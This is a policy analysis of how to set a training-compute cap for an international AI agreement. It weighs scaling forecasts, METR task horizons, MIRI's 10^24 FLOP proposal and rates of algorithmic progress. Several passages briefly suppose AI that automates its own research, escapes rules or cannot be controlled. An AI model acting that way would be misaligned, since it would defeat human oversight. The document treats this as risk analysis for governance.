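The forecast for RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, was the least certain. Its 95% interval for when agents would match the expert baseline ran from August 2025 to May 2033. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it will increase about 46,000-fold over that period. A drafter who wants a cap to prevent automated AI research would need a much narrower estimate.

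### Task length

Percentage scores have a ceiling, so many forecasters now prefer to measure the length of the tasks an AI can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. This length, called the AI's time horizon, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family were trained in much the same way. They found that the time horizon grows roughly as compute to the power 0.454. At that rate, a model trained with ten times the compute can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long, and with a thousand times the compute,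 about 23 times as long.

That is probably the most useful result here for comparing caps. If it holds, a model trained at Aguirre's 10^27 FLOP could handle tasks about 23 times as long as one trained at MIRI's 10^24 with the same methods. But the evidence comes from only two model families, the researchers estimated the Qwen time horizons from other tests, and the trend seems to level off for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the result as decisive.

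An informal 2025 post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, found a steeper trend by comparing models from many developers. Ten times the compute was associated with tasks five times as long, or 3.2 times as long among four GPT models. The author acknowledged that the fit combined the effects of compute and better algorithms. At the fivefold rate, the thousandfold range of caps corresponds to a range of about 120 times in task length, compared with 23 times in the other estimate.

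The post also extends the trend to superintelligence. It suggests that a "weak" superintelligence could do a task that would take a person 100 years, and calculates that training one would need about 10^35 FLOP. On that basis, every cap in the usual range would be at least a hundred million times too strict. But this estimate depends mostly on the definition of superintelligence. A commenter pointed out that AI able to do projects of two and a half months could already speed up AI research a great deal, which would change the trend long before AI could do 100-year tasks.

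Whitfill and colleagues' forecasts have a related limitation. Their model assumes that computing power, not researchers' labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms. They note that this rules out a runaway process in which AI systems doing research improve AI without needing more chips. MIRI fears something close to that process, so a drafter who shares MIRI's aim can't use the model to show that a cap is safe. Even under the model's assumptions, AI ability would keep improving under a fixed training cap. If algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, as the researchers estimate, the time horizon would still grow about 1.8-fold a year.

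### From test scores to danger

Even if a drafter could predict every test score exactly, they would still have to decide which score is dangerous, and developers are cautious about this. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares models on the chemistry part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. The models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, where guessing would give 25%. The report warns that a higher score does not by itself demonstrate an operational ability to make chemical weapons. Making a weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, which a multiple-choice test does not measure.

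For biological weapons, the same report concludes that Beam adds nothing material to what people can already do with openly available models. This comparison is a sensible way to judge one more release, but it makes the level a developer calls dangerous depend on what others have already published. That level could rise as more capable models become available. A drafter who wants a fixed danger level needs to compare what people can do with a model to what they can do without any AI.

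Fogelson and colleagues note that some dangers arrive more or less completely once a model passes a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Extra ability beyond that level adds little danger. Limiting compute only delays these dangers, because better chips and algorithms eventually let developers with small budgets reach the same level. A cap on total operations removes the benefit of cheaper chips, but developers would still gain from better algorithms.

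Other dangers have no obvious ceiling. The number of computer systems an AI can attack at once, or the speed of its attacks, may keep growing with compute. Safety scores can improve even as the expected harm grows. If a model misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but can do ten times as much damage each time, the expected harm is five times as high. This kind of danger may have no single threshold, so the drafter has to decide how much harm is acceptable.

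### Working back from the first warnings

A drafter could avoid most of this extrapolation by looking for the first models that their own developers thought might be dangerous. MIRI notes that AI companies have recently begun to say they cannot rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

Claude Opus 4 is the clearest early case. Anthropic released it in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because the company could no longer rule out this kind of help, as it had for earlier models. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user, but did not disclose how much compute was used to train it.

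Epoch AI's speculative range for Claude Opus 4's training compute starts at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a drafter who thinks Anthropic's warning about the model marks the dangerous level would want a cap below that. PauseAI's proposed cap is low enough, but Aguirre's is not.

The first warning, issued for Claude Opus 4, is a weak argument for any exact figure. "Cannot rule out" describes the limits of a company's tests, and a company with stricter tests might have said it sooner. Grok-3 had come out three months earlier and took about three times as much compute as Claude Opus 4, on Epoch AI's figures, so the timing of the first warning depended partly on which company had a policy that required one. By MIRI's estimates, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B came near the frontier with no more than a tenth of the low figure for Claude Opus 4, so later models might reach the same threshold with far less compute.

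The warnings also concern help with weapons, which is a different danger from superintelligence. They give a drafter who wants to prevent both dangers a reason to choose a lower cap, but they provide very little evidence about how much compute superintelligence would need.

### Why MIRI does not extrapolate

MIRI considered this method but decided not to derive its cap from it, partly because of the chain of steps described above. Loss alone does not show what a model can do, so someone has to connect it to real abilities, either through indistinguishability, as Barnett and Besiroglu do, or through tests. MIRI considers it notoriously difficult to make sure that a test matches real-world ability.

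MIRI's other main objection is that scaling laws hold algorithms and data quality fixed, while both are improving rapidly. MIRI accepts that models will become more capable as developers use more compute, but thinks this is much less specific than a cap requires.

MIRI allows that researchers might be able to make solid predictions once a halt had effectively stopped progress on algorithms and data. Such predictions would help with revising a cap, but someone has to choose the first cap before that progress has stopped.

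Scaling trends seem better suited to comparing two caps than to showing that either is safe. Whitfill and colleagues found roughly the same relationship between compute and task length in two model families with different algorithms. If that result holds up, a negotiator could estimate how much extra ability a tenfold higher cap would allow, without knowing where the danger begins.

### Forecasts that expected too little

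Forecasts of AI progress have sometimes been too low. Cotra underestimated progress mainly because algorithms improved faster than she had assumed. Pimpale and colleagues warned that they might be underestimating it too, because they had left out gains from extra compute at inference time.

Suppose a forecaster predicts that the best models will score 32% on a hard test in two years, and they score 94% instead. This error doesn't necessarily make a cap based on the forecast too high. The forecaster may have been right about how much ability a given amount of compute produces, and only underestimated how much compute developers would use by then. In that case, the cap would need no change.

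But extra compute would be a very poor explanation for a miss this large. Under Fogelson and colleagues' formula with the original Chinchilla constants, going from 32% to 94% by scaling alone would take more than 100 million times as much training compute. The formula is crude, especially for problems that need long reasoning, but even if training compute grew fivefold a year, an increase that large would take more than 11 years. Most of the miss would have to come from things that scaling laws hold fixed or leave out, such as better training methods and more computation when the model answers.

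Those errors make a cap too generous. If the same forecaster had estimated how much training compute a 94% score would need, the estimate would probably have been far too high, and a cap just below it would have allowed the models that reached that score. A drafter who relies on a forecast should therefore allow for the dangerous level being well below the forecast level, though the method doesn't show how far below.

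## Setting the cap below the frontier as a safety margin

Existing models, brains and scaling trends don't show how much compute it would take to train a dangerous AI. Some advocates of a cap therefore argue that governments should cap new training runs well below the compute developers have already used, even though this will rule out many harmless models. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil made this argument in 2023, and MIRI made it at greater length in 2025. Both proposed a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

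Engineers usually measure a safety margin from a known point of failure, such as the load that would break a bridge. Nobody knows that point for AI, so these proposals measure from existing models, and the size of the margin depends on which model is used. In 2023, a cap of 10^24 FLOP was about a twentieth of the estimated training compute for GPT-4. By the time MIRI published its agreement, it was a five-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run. But it was still a third of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a more efficient model that MIRI counts as near the state of the art in August 2025.

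### Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) presents a treaty that Miotti drafted with Wasil. The treaty forbids AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Between that and a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, anyone who develops or uses a system must show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits, information security and predictions of dangerous abilities. The treaty also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they take.

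The upper prohibition would require countries to ban the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, by both civilians and armed forces. OpenAI would have had to shut down GPT-4, which was eight months old at the time.

The draft defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Most developers already trained large models mainly in 16-bit arithmetic, so a literal reading would have left out almost all the operations in their runs. MIRI's agreement avoids this by counting the total operations in the format the developer used or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

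Miotti and Wasil justified the cap's level in the policy paper that accompanied the treaty. They argued that AI performance had depended heavily on the amount of hardware, and cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1998 prediction that computers would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. GPT-4 already scored at the 90th percentile on the bar exam, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. New algorithms also kept making models more capable at the same level of compute. They also argued that the cap would not affect the vast majority of AI development, which needed far less than 10^24 FLOP.

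These are reasons to think that human-level AI might not have been far beyond GPT-4, so they support a cap somewhere below GPT-4's training compute. They don't favour 10^24 FLOP over 10^23 or 5 × 10^24. The closest the paper comes to deriving 10^24 is a remark that it is "around the size of ChatGPT". This presumably refers to the older model behind the free version, since GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute. The paper also warns that human-level AI might escape the rules if the threshold is "too low", which must be a mistake for "too high".

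The more important part of Miotti and Wasil's case concerns the burden of proof. They object to company policies under which developers keep scaling up until tests find something dangerous. In other high-risk industries, they point out, a company has to show that its plans are safe before proceeding. A cap below the frontier applies the same principle to a whole class of models. Models above 10^24 FLOP are banned without anyone having to show that they are dangerous, and the ban stays until an international agency has compelling evidence that it can build and deploy human-level AI safely.

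Miotti seems to have moved away from his 2023 figure. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, lists the thresholds in eight proposals, four of which include a strict cap on training. MIRI's threshold is the lowest, and the entry under Miotti's name is 10^27 FLOP, which is a thousand times his 2023 figure and the same as Aguirre's.

### MIRI's two thresholds

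MIRI also proposes two levels, but sets the lower one at 10^22 FLOP, ten times the lower level in the 2023 treaty. Anyone may train below that level without asking permission. Models of this size have so far appeared innocuous, and hobbyists are unlikely to exceed the limit by accident.

A developer needs advance permission for a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Its government has to submit the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total compute. On-site inspectors from the United States and China then check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Both countries' inspectors must approve the run in writing, and either side can demand changes. An international technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

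An earlier draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website was more lenient, since it treated a lack of response from the treaty's agency within 30 days as approval. The November version treats it as a refusal, so the effective cap could be 10^22 FLOP for a developer that either the US or Chinese government distrusts.

The agreement prohibits new training above 10^24 FLOP and sets a separate, lower limit on post-training. It presumes that anyone who breaks these limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. MIRI estimates that a run at the cap would cost only around a million dollars, so the prohibition would affect some universities and small companies as well as large companies.

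MIRI argues for setting the cap this low mainly by comparing AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is. Aaron Scher, the agreement's lead author, made this comparison in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025), a talk given three months before the agreement came out, and concluded that the driver should probably brake. MIRI later used the same comparison to explain its thresholds and argued more firmly that not knowing how much compute superintelligence requires is a reason to stop, because going over the edge is so much worse than stopping early.

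The comparison to braking a car supports stopping at the current level, which on its own suggests a cap at the 2025 frontier of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. MIRI arrives at the lower figure of 10^24 FLOP by accounting for better algorithms. Models near the state of the art already needed only a few times 10^24 FLOP, and the amount was falling. The lower cap would therefore set back ability much less than the 500-fold cut in compute suggests.

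MIRI calls its proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP a gamble. It says it is not committed to that figure and expects negotiators to give it much more thought. The performance of existing models provides some evidence for the cap, since it gives an idea of what is safe with mid-2025 algorithms. But it doesn't show what somebody might build at 10^24 FLOP with everything known by the time the agreement starts.

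Existing models would stay in use, so current users would lose only the improvements they would have got from later models. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. The developers of many had published the weights, so no government could realistically stop people from running them. The cap is much easier to accept than the 2023 treaty, which would have banned the use of all these models.

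MIRI cites arms-control treaties as precedents for a numerical cap. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits below what navies already had, and the signatories scrapped dozens of large warships. Under the START treaty of 1991, each side had to phase out more than four thousand warheads. These examples show that rival powers will sometimes accept a numerical limit, even one below what they already have. They give less support to MIRI's reasoning for its number, because the negotiators knew fairly well what a battleship or a warhead could do.

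### A limit on chips

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI apply the same reasoning to hardware. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to keep more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024, the chips that do most AI computation, without international monitoring.

This limit of eight chips is much stricter than a cap on training runs, because it applies before anyone has trained anything. Eight Nvidia H100 chips, running at half their 16-bit peak speed, would take about a month to reach 10^22 FLOP and about eight years to reach 10^24. Scher's August talk used the same limit, and MIRI's November agreement doubled it to 16.

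In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that setting the limit too low would make it harder for a few people to pursue interesting projects, while setting it too high would kill everyone. They don't think the first loss is large enough to justify finding out exactly how big a data centre can be before it becomes risky. Nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so the rule would affect very few private owners.

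This argument is fairly strong for a limit on chips in private hands, because making that limit too strict would do little harm. It is weaker for a cap on all training, which would deprive everyone of whatever later models could have done. It also gives no reason to stop at any particular level. The same reasoning would justify a limit of four chips, or one, and at some point the rule would affect ordinary computer owners. Transformer's *Book Review* calls Yudkowsky and Soares's policy remedies "draconian", although their limit on chips requires only monitoring. Their ban on publishing research into more powerful AI techniques is more drastic.

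### Weighing risk against benefit

The trade-off is easier to see with numbers, although nobody has real ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the dangerous level lies somewhere between 10^25 and 10^30 FLOP, and that each of the five factors of ten in that range is equally likely to contain it. The chance that a cap permits a dangerous model is then the share of the range that lies below the cap:

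risk = (exponent of the cap − 25) / 5

A cap of 10^25 FLOP carries no risk, one of 10^26 carries 20%, and one of 10^27 carries 40%.

These percentages depend almost entirely on the invented range. The table shows what happens when the range moves or widens.

| Invented range for the dangerous level | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^26 | Cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 to 10^30 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
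| 10^24 to 10^29 | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 10^27 to 10^32 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10^22 to 10^32 | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |

Lowering the whole range by a factor of ten adds 20 percentage points to the risk of a 10^25 cap. Someone sure that danger starts above 10^27 FLOP would see no safety benefit in setting the cap any lower, while someone with a very wide range would consider no cap in the table safe. People who disagree about the right cap may therefore disagree only about where the range begins.

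The risk also has to be compared with what a higher cap would bring. In the first row, raising the cap from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP means an 80% chance of gaining the benefits of better AI and a 20% chance of a disaster. The change is worth making only if:

0.8 × benefit > 0.2 × loss

The benefit would have to be worth more than a quarter of everything the disaster would destroy. If the disaster is human extinction, hardly any benefit could be that large. The benefit here is also only getting better AI sooner, because governments could raise the cap later if researchers learned how to make such models safe. Even if the extra risk were 1%, the benefit would have to be worth more than about a hundredth of the loss.

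This is why people who take extinction seriously tend to favour a low cap even when they think disaster is unlikely at any given level. For someone who thinks the worst realistic outcome is a serious but recoverable accident, a tenfold increase in compute could easily be worth a small risk, and a cap below the frontier would seem to give up a lot for a little extra safety.

The first row doesn't account for the fact that developers have trained models with up to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, none of which has caused a catastrophe. If this proves the dangerous level is higher, the range shrinks to between 5 × 10^26 and 10^30. A cap of 10^27 would then carry a risk of about 9%, but caps of 10^25 and 10^26 would both carry none, so there would be no safety reason to set the cap below the frontier.

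MIRI's position makes sense only if the dangerous level can fall. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for any given ability by a factor of 100, the range for the dangerous level would run from 5 × 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP. The risk would be about 9% for a cap of 10^25, 39% for 10^26 and 70% for 10^27, while a cap of 10^24 would still be below the whole range. As with GPT-4, a safe record justifies a cap only while training methods stay the same. MIRI wants to ban the research that would improve them, but it expects progress before the ban starts and can't be certain the ban would hold.

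### Objections to a low cap

The most obvious objection to a cap this low is that it gives up too much. MIRI admits that its agreement would forgo beneficial abilities, surrender the American lead in AI, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. It answers that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that governments already take strict measures against much less likely dangers, as in nuclear power. By the earlier arithmetic, a 10% risk of extinction would be justified only by a benefit worth more than a ninth of everything humanity stands to lose. But the 10% covers all future advances in AI, not just those from raising the cap tenfold, so the case for 10^24 over 10^25 is weaker than MIRI suggests.

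A lower cap could also forgo safety benefits, because more capable models might help researchers solve the alignment problem of making AI reliably pursue what people intend. Someone who believes this would want the cap to allow the most capable model people can still control, and would see a lower one as wasting the pause. MIRI replies that early human-level systems might not be able to solve such hard problems quickly or be trustworthy enough to use, and that more capable systems would be more dangerous to create. The disagreement is about whether AI can do the hard parts of safety research before it is capable enough to be a threat. Nobody has shown this either way, and a drafter's view of it could reasonably change the cap by a factor of ten or more.

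Critics can also call the number arbitrary. Nothing special happens at 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI gives no calculation that rules out 3 × 10^23 or 3 × 10^24. Most legal limits are arbitrary in this way, including the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, and a clear line prevents arguments over what vague words mean. The objection is more serious when applied to the factor of ten, because the fog comparison explains why the cap should be low but not how low. The lower bound has to be based on the value of the models the cap would prevent and the difficulty of policing small runs.

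The cap also looks extreme next to existing law. A reader of MIRI's post pointed out that the threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU AI Act and 10^26 in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models. Politicians might dismiss a ban on models that regulators don't yet consider worth reporting. The same reader suspected that legislators had based these thresholds on political feasibility rather than an analysis of safety, and a member of MIRI's team agreed. This partly answers the objection, but the thresholds are still good evidence of what legislatures have been willing to accept.

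Other critics worry that 10^24 FLOP is already too high. Another reader of the post thought that superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in about 27 hours. The reader didn't propose a cap that low, because no government could enforce it, and concluded that any workable plan has to avoid depending on one. Byrnes's estimate for a brain-like AI, roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, raises the same problem on a smaller scale. In both cases the danger comes from algorithms that nobody has yet discovered, and further cuts to the cap soon become impractical. MIRI's answer is again to restrict research, though Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this can't last forever. On the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, they note that people could study existing language models and find more efficient methods in them.

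A low cap also creates pressure for exceptions. If 10^24 FLOP is well below the dangerous level, many useful models above it would be harmless, and governments will want to build them. Miotti and Wasil allowed for this with their multinational consortium, as Bilge did with the joint laboratory that Scholefield and colleagues describe. Such an exemption is hard to reconcile with the reason for the cap. If nobody knows how to control a model above the limit, an international laboratory doesn't either. Better security might prevent theft, but controlling the model is a different problem. The draft treaty contains no clear exemption for the consortium, although it would create an agency to research highly powerful systems.

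MIRI's exceptions, such as the one for medical technology, depend on what the model is for, not on who develops it. This is easier to defend, since a large model trained only on medical scans is unlikely to take over the world. But somebody has to judge whether a medical model is narrow enough, and a company with a general model has a strong incentive to call it a medical one. The November agreement lets any member of the executive council veto an exception. The United States and China would be the first members, so each would have to be satisfied that the other's project was harmless. That should keep exceptions rare, though the two governments could approve each other's projects if both wanted larger models.

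### Whether today's frontier is still below the danger

MIRI's agreement lets people keep existing models because MIRI believed in November 2025 that those models weren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense. Scher had said that August that a treaty could ban large training runs and leave other uses of AI alone because, to his knowledge, nobody had trained a dangerous model. If somebody had, the treaty would have to draw the line elsewhere.

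MIRI fears both superintelligence and AI that could automate AI research, because the latter might quickly produce something far more capable. The 2026 conference version of its agreement cites independent experts whose median dates for such automation range from 2028 to 2033. MIRI also had anecdotal evidence in 2025 that AI was beginning to speed up development inside AI companies.

By late 2026 the evidence was no longer only anecdotal. METR estimated that the use of AI in research and development accounted for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for more than half of the increase, then AI contributes between 0.5 and 1 of the new total, or between a quarter and a half of all current progress, in addition to any help it was already giving before the increase.

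The calculation is rough and covers only one company and one kind of task. It doesn't show that AI can run a research programme without people. But MIRI's test is whether an AI "can substantially automate AI development", and a quarter to a half of progress seems substantial. So the premise still holds for superintelligence but probably no longer holds for automated research.

A lower training cap would do nothing about this, because the models that speed up research already exist and MIRI's agreement would let their owners keep running them. MIRI anticipated this problem, writing that if an AI that can substantially automate AI development already exists, governments would have to control inference as well as training, because the AI could find more efficient algorithms that make up for the limits on hardware. Its current agreement concentrates on training, and MIRI warns that controls on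 inference would be more invasive.

Part of the difficulty is that running a model takes far less compute than training one. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep unmonitored under the agreement, would need years to train a model at the cap. But at half their 16-bit peak speed, the same chips could in theory generate about 130,000 tokens a second from a model that uses 30 billion parameters for each token. Memory limits would reduce that considerably, but the chips could still produce as much text as thousands of people.

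Enforcement of the research ban would have to change too. Scher was somewhat reassured by the small number of people to watch, perhaps one or two thousand technical staff at the leading companies and about 100,000 in the wider field. Inspectors can interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. But he added that this works only while humans do most of the research. Once AI does it, inspectors have to find out whether anybody is running a capable model and what they are asking it to do.

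Miotti's 2023 treaty would have dealt with this more directly, because its ban above 10^24 FLOP covers possession and use. A ban on use is hopeless for models whose weights are already public, as MIRI says. It is more realistic for the models in METR's estimate, which Anthropic runs on servers it controls or rents. Governments could forbid companies from using such models for AI research, without restricting ordinary customers, and could check compliance by inspecting a fairly small number of large data centres. But the rule would have to distinguish AI research from other programming, and it would become much less effective once someone published the weights of a model of similar ability.

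This makes the timing of a halt as important as its level. MIRI's *Summary* (April 2026) describes four possible courses for AI policy. In one, countries first develop an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict AI, and perhaps agree to a halt later. That order is politically easier, and the monitoring would be useful in any case. But companies would keep training in the meantime, and the eventual cap would leave in use the models that existed when the halt began, not those that MIRI judged safe in 2025.

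## Allowing for better algorithms and revising the number

A cap written in FLOP gets looser over time even if the number stays the same, because researchers keep finding better algorithms and better training data. A developer who trains right up to the cap every year gets a more capable model every year. Drafters have to allow for progress before the cap takes effect and decide whether the number should change afterwards.

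The usual measure of algorithmic progress is how much less compute developers need each year to reach a given level of ability. A threefold reduction means they need a third as much as the year before. Published estimates range from about a 1.6-fold to a 60-fold reduction a year.

### How fast the requirement falls

The standard figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The results show how well each model predicted the next token in a few standard collections of text. Ho and colleagues took the Chinchilla formula for loss and replaced the real numbers of parameters and tokens with "effective" ones that grow over time:

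effective parameters = parameters × e^(a × years)

effective tokens = tokens × e^(b × years)

Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b. In the best fit, this rate is about 0.99 a year, which means the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7-fold fall each year (interval 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold), which most people round to threefold.

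The true uncertainty is wider. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, the study's lead author, re-examined the evidence. The original model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Ho now calls this assumption clearly false, and correcting it could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the interval becomes 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

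MIRI used the threefold figure in November 2025 but said that more recent data showed a much faster trend and that the evidence was "forthcoming". That evidence was presumably *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which came out a month later. Scher sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten widely used tests. For each score, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and almost 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines. Scher's best guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

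The individual lines are very noisy, ranging from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. A commenter argued that a method with such results can't be reliable, but agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress. When asked for a forecast, they expected the compute needed to match a leading DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026, not far from Scher's 20-fold.

Scher also compared two of Alibaba's models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out about seven and a half months later, took about a tenth as much compute to train, and did better on tests. At that rate, the compute needed for training would fall about 40-fold a year. But the newer model is more expensive to run because it writes many more tokens before it answers, so the saving in training compute came partly from using more compute at inference.

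Other recent estimates mostly fall between threefold and twentyfold:

- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale and gives a central estimate of sixfold. It uses three generations of Meta's Llama models to work out how much ability comes from compute alone. The first two generations give fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, and the full range is from no progress to 50-fold.
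- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold.
- Ho's best guess in February 2026 was tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. This includes post-training, which the 2024 study left out.
- *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) looks at the price of running models. For models with published weights, the price of reaching a fixed score on hard science questions fell about threefold a year after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware.

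These studies disagree partly because they measure two different things. Scher measures catch-up, or how quickly developers can match an existing model with less compute. The other is frontier progress, in which better methods produce abilities that no model had before. Catch-up is probably faster, because developers who are behind can learn from the leader's published methods and from its models' outputs. Training on another model's outputs, called distillation, can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI's newsletter cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the training compute.

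A drafter who assumes threefold algorithmic progress a year for the first few years of a cap is probably too optimistic, while one who assumes 20-fold for decades is probably too pessimistic. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP like MIRI's, people could keep using existing models trained with up to 500 times as much compute, and developers could learn from them. If the compute needed to match a given model fell 20-fold a year, models trained at the cap would match the best of these in about two years. Developers would then have no better model to copy, and progress would slow to whatever new ideas could add at 10^24 FLOP.

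### Whether the gains depend on growing compute

Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient in nine years. To find out where such a large gain could have come from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

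Most of the remaining gain seems to come from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. The transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute of typical 2023 models and estimate a 352-fold advantage for an early transformer. On a logarithmic scale, they attribute 88% of the progress they can explain to this switch and to the Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and text. Their total is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

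If developers gained mainly by applying a few good ideas to ever larger runs, the gains should shrink once a cap stops the runs from growing. That would help a fixed cap stay effective. Gundlach and colleagues say that regulatory limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

There are reasons to be careful about relying on this. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure is an extrapolation by a factor of about 100,000. Ho also points out that models improved a lot over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. And *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods that favour large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. Under a cap, they would have good reason to look for methods that work well at the cap.

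In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested old and new methods directly. They took a published model design and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. The compute needed to reach a given score fell only 1.57-fold a year. Over the whole period, better text reduced it 12-fold and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, and they expect that they missed gains that appear only in larger models. They also left out post-training and synthetic data, so 1.57-fold is best treated as a minimum.

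An average rate can also hide large differences between companies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold over the period it covers, but that developers can differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for the same ability. If a drafter bases the cap on a typical developer's models, the most efficient developer could stay under it and still train a far more capable model than the drafter intended.

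Tenfold a year seems a reasonable planning figure for the period before a cap takes effect. Compute is still growing and larger models are still appearing, so even gains that depend on scale will keep coming. Once the cap is in place, the rate could fall to twofold or threefold a year, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

### What two years of progress do to a cap

Suppose governments agree today on a cap of 10^24 FLOP that takes effect in two years. If the compute requirement falls by a factor r each year, then:

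what the cap will allow, in today's terms = 10^24 × r^2

cap that would cancel the gain = 10^24 / r^2

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10^24 FLOP buys in two years, in today's terms | Cap that cancels the gain | Years until 10^24 FLOP buys what 10^27 buys now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 2.5 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 15 |
| 2.1-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^23 | 9 |
| 3-fold | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 6 |
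| 6-fold | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4 |
| 10-fold | 10^26 | 10^22 | 3 |
| 20-fold | 4 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^21 | 2.3 |
| 60-fold | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 1.7 |

At threefold a year, a two-year delay uses up most of a tenfold safety margin. At 20-fold a year, it uses up nearly all of the 500-fold gap between MIRI's cap and the largest known training run. The bottom row shouldn't be taken literally. It uses a catch-up rate, but nobody is known to have trained a model with 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP for others to catch up with.

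The third column shows that the obvious remedy quickly becomes impractical. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the cap would have to start at 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI would only begin monitoring. At 20-fold, it would have to start at a quarter of that.

MIRI published its figure of 10^24 FLOP in November 2025 and expected an agreement to take effect one to two years later. A year has now passed. To be as strict today as 10^24 FLOP was then, a cap would have to be about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, or 10^23 FLOP if it improves tenfold.

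Even slow algorithmic progress eventually makes a fixed cap ineffective. *A Narrow Path* aims to hold off superintelligence for at least 20 years. If training methods became 1.57 times more efficient each year, they would be about 8,000 times more efficient after 20 years, and a cap of 10^24 FLOP would then allow what takes about 8 × 10^27 FLOP today.

### Gains outside the main training run

Developers can also improve a model without changing its main training run. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques such as fine-tuning, better prompting and giving a model tools. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, they found that a single technique usually improved a model as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would.

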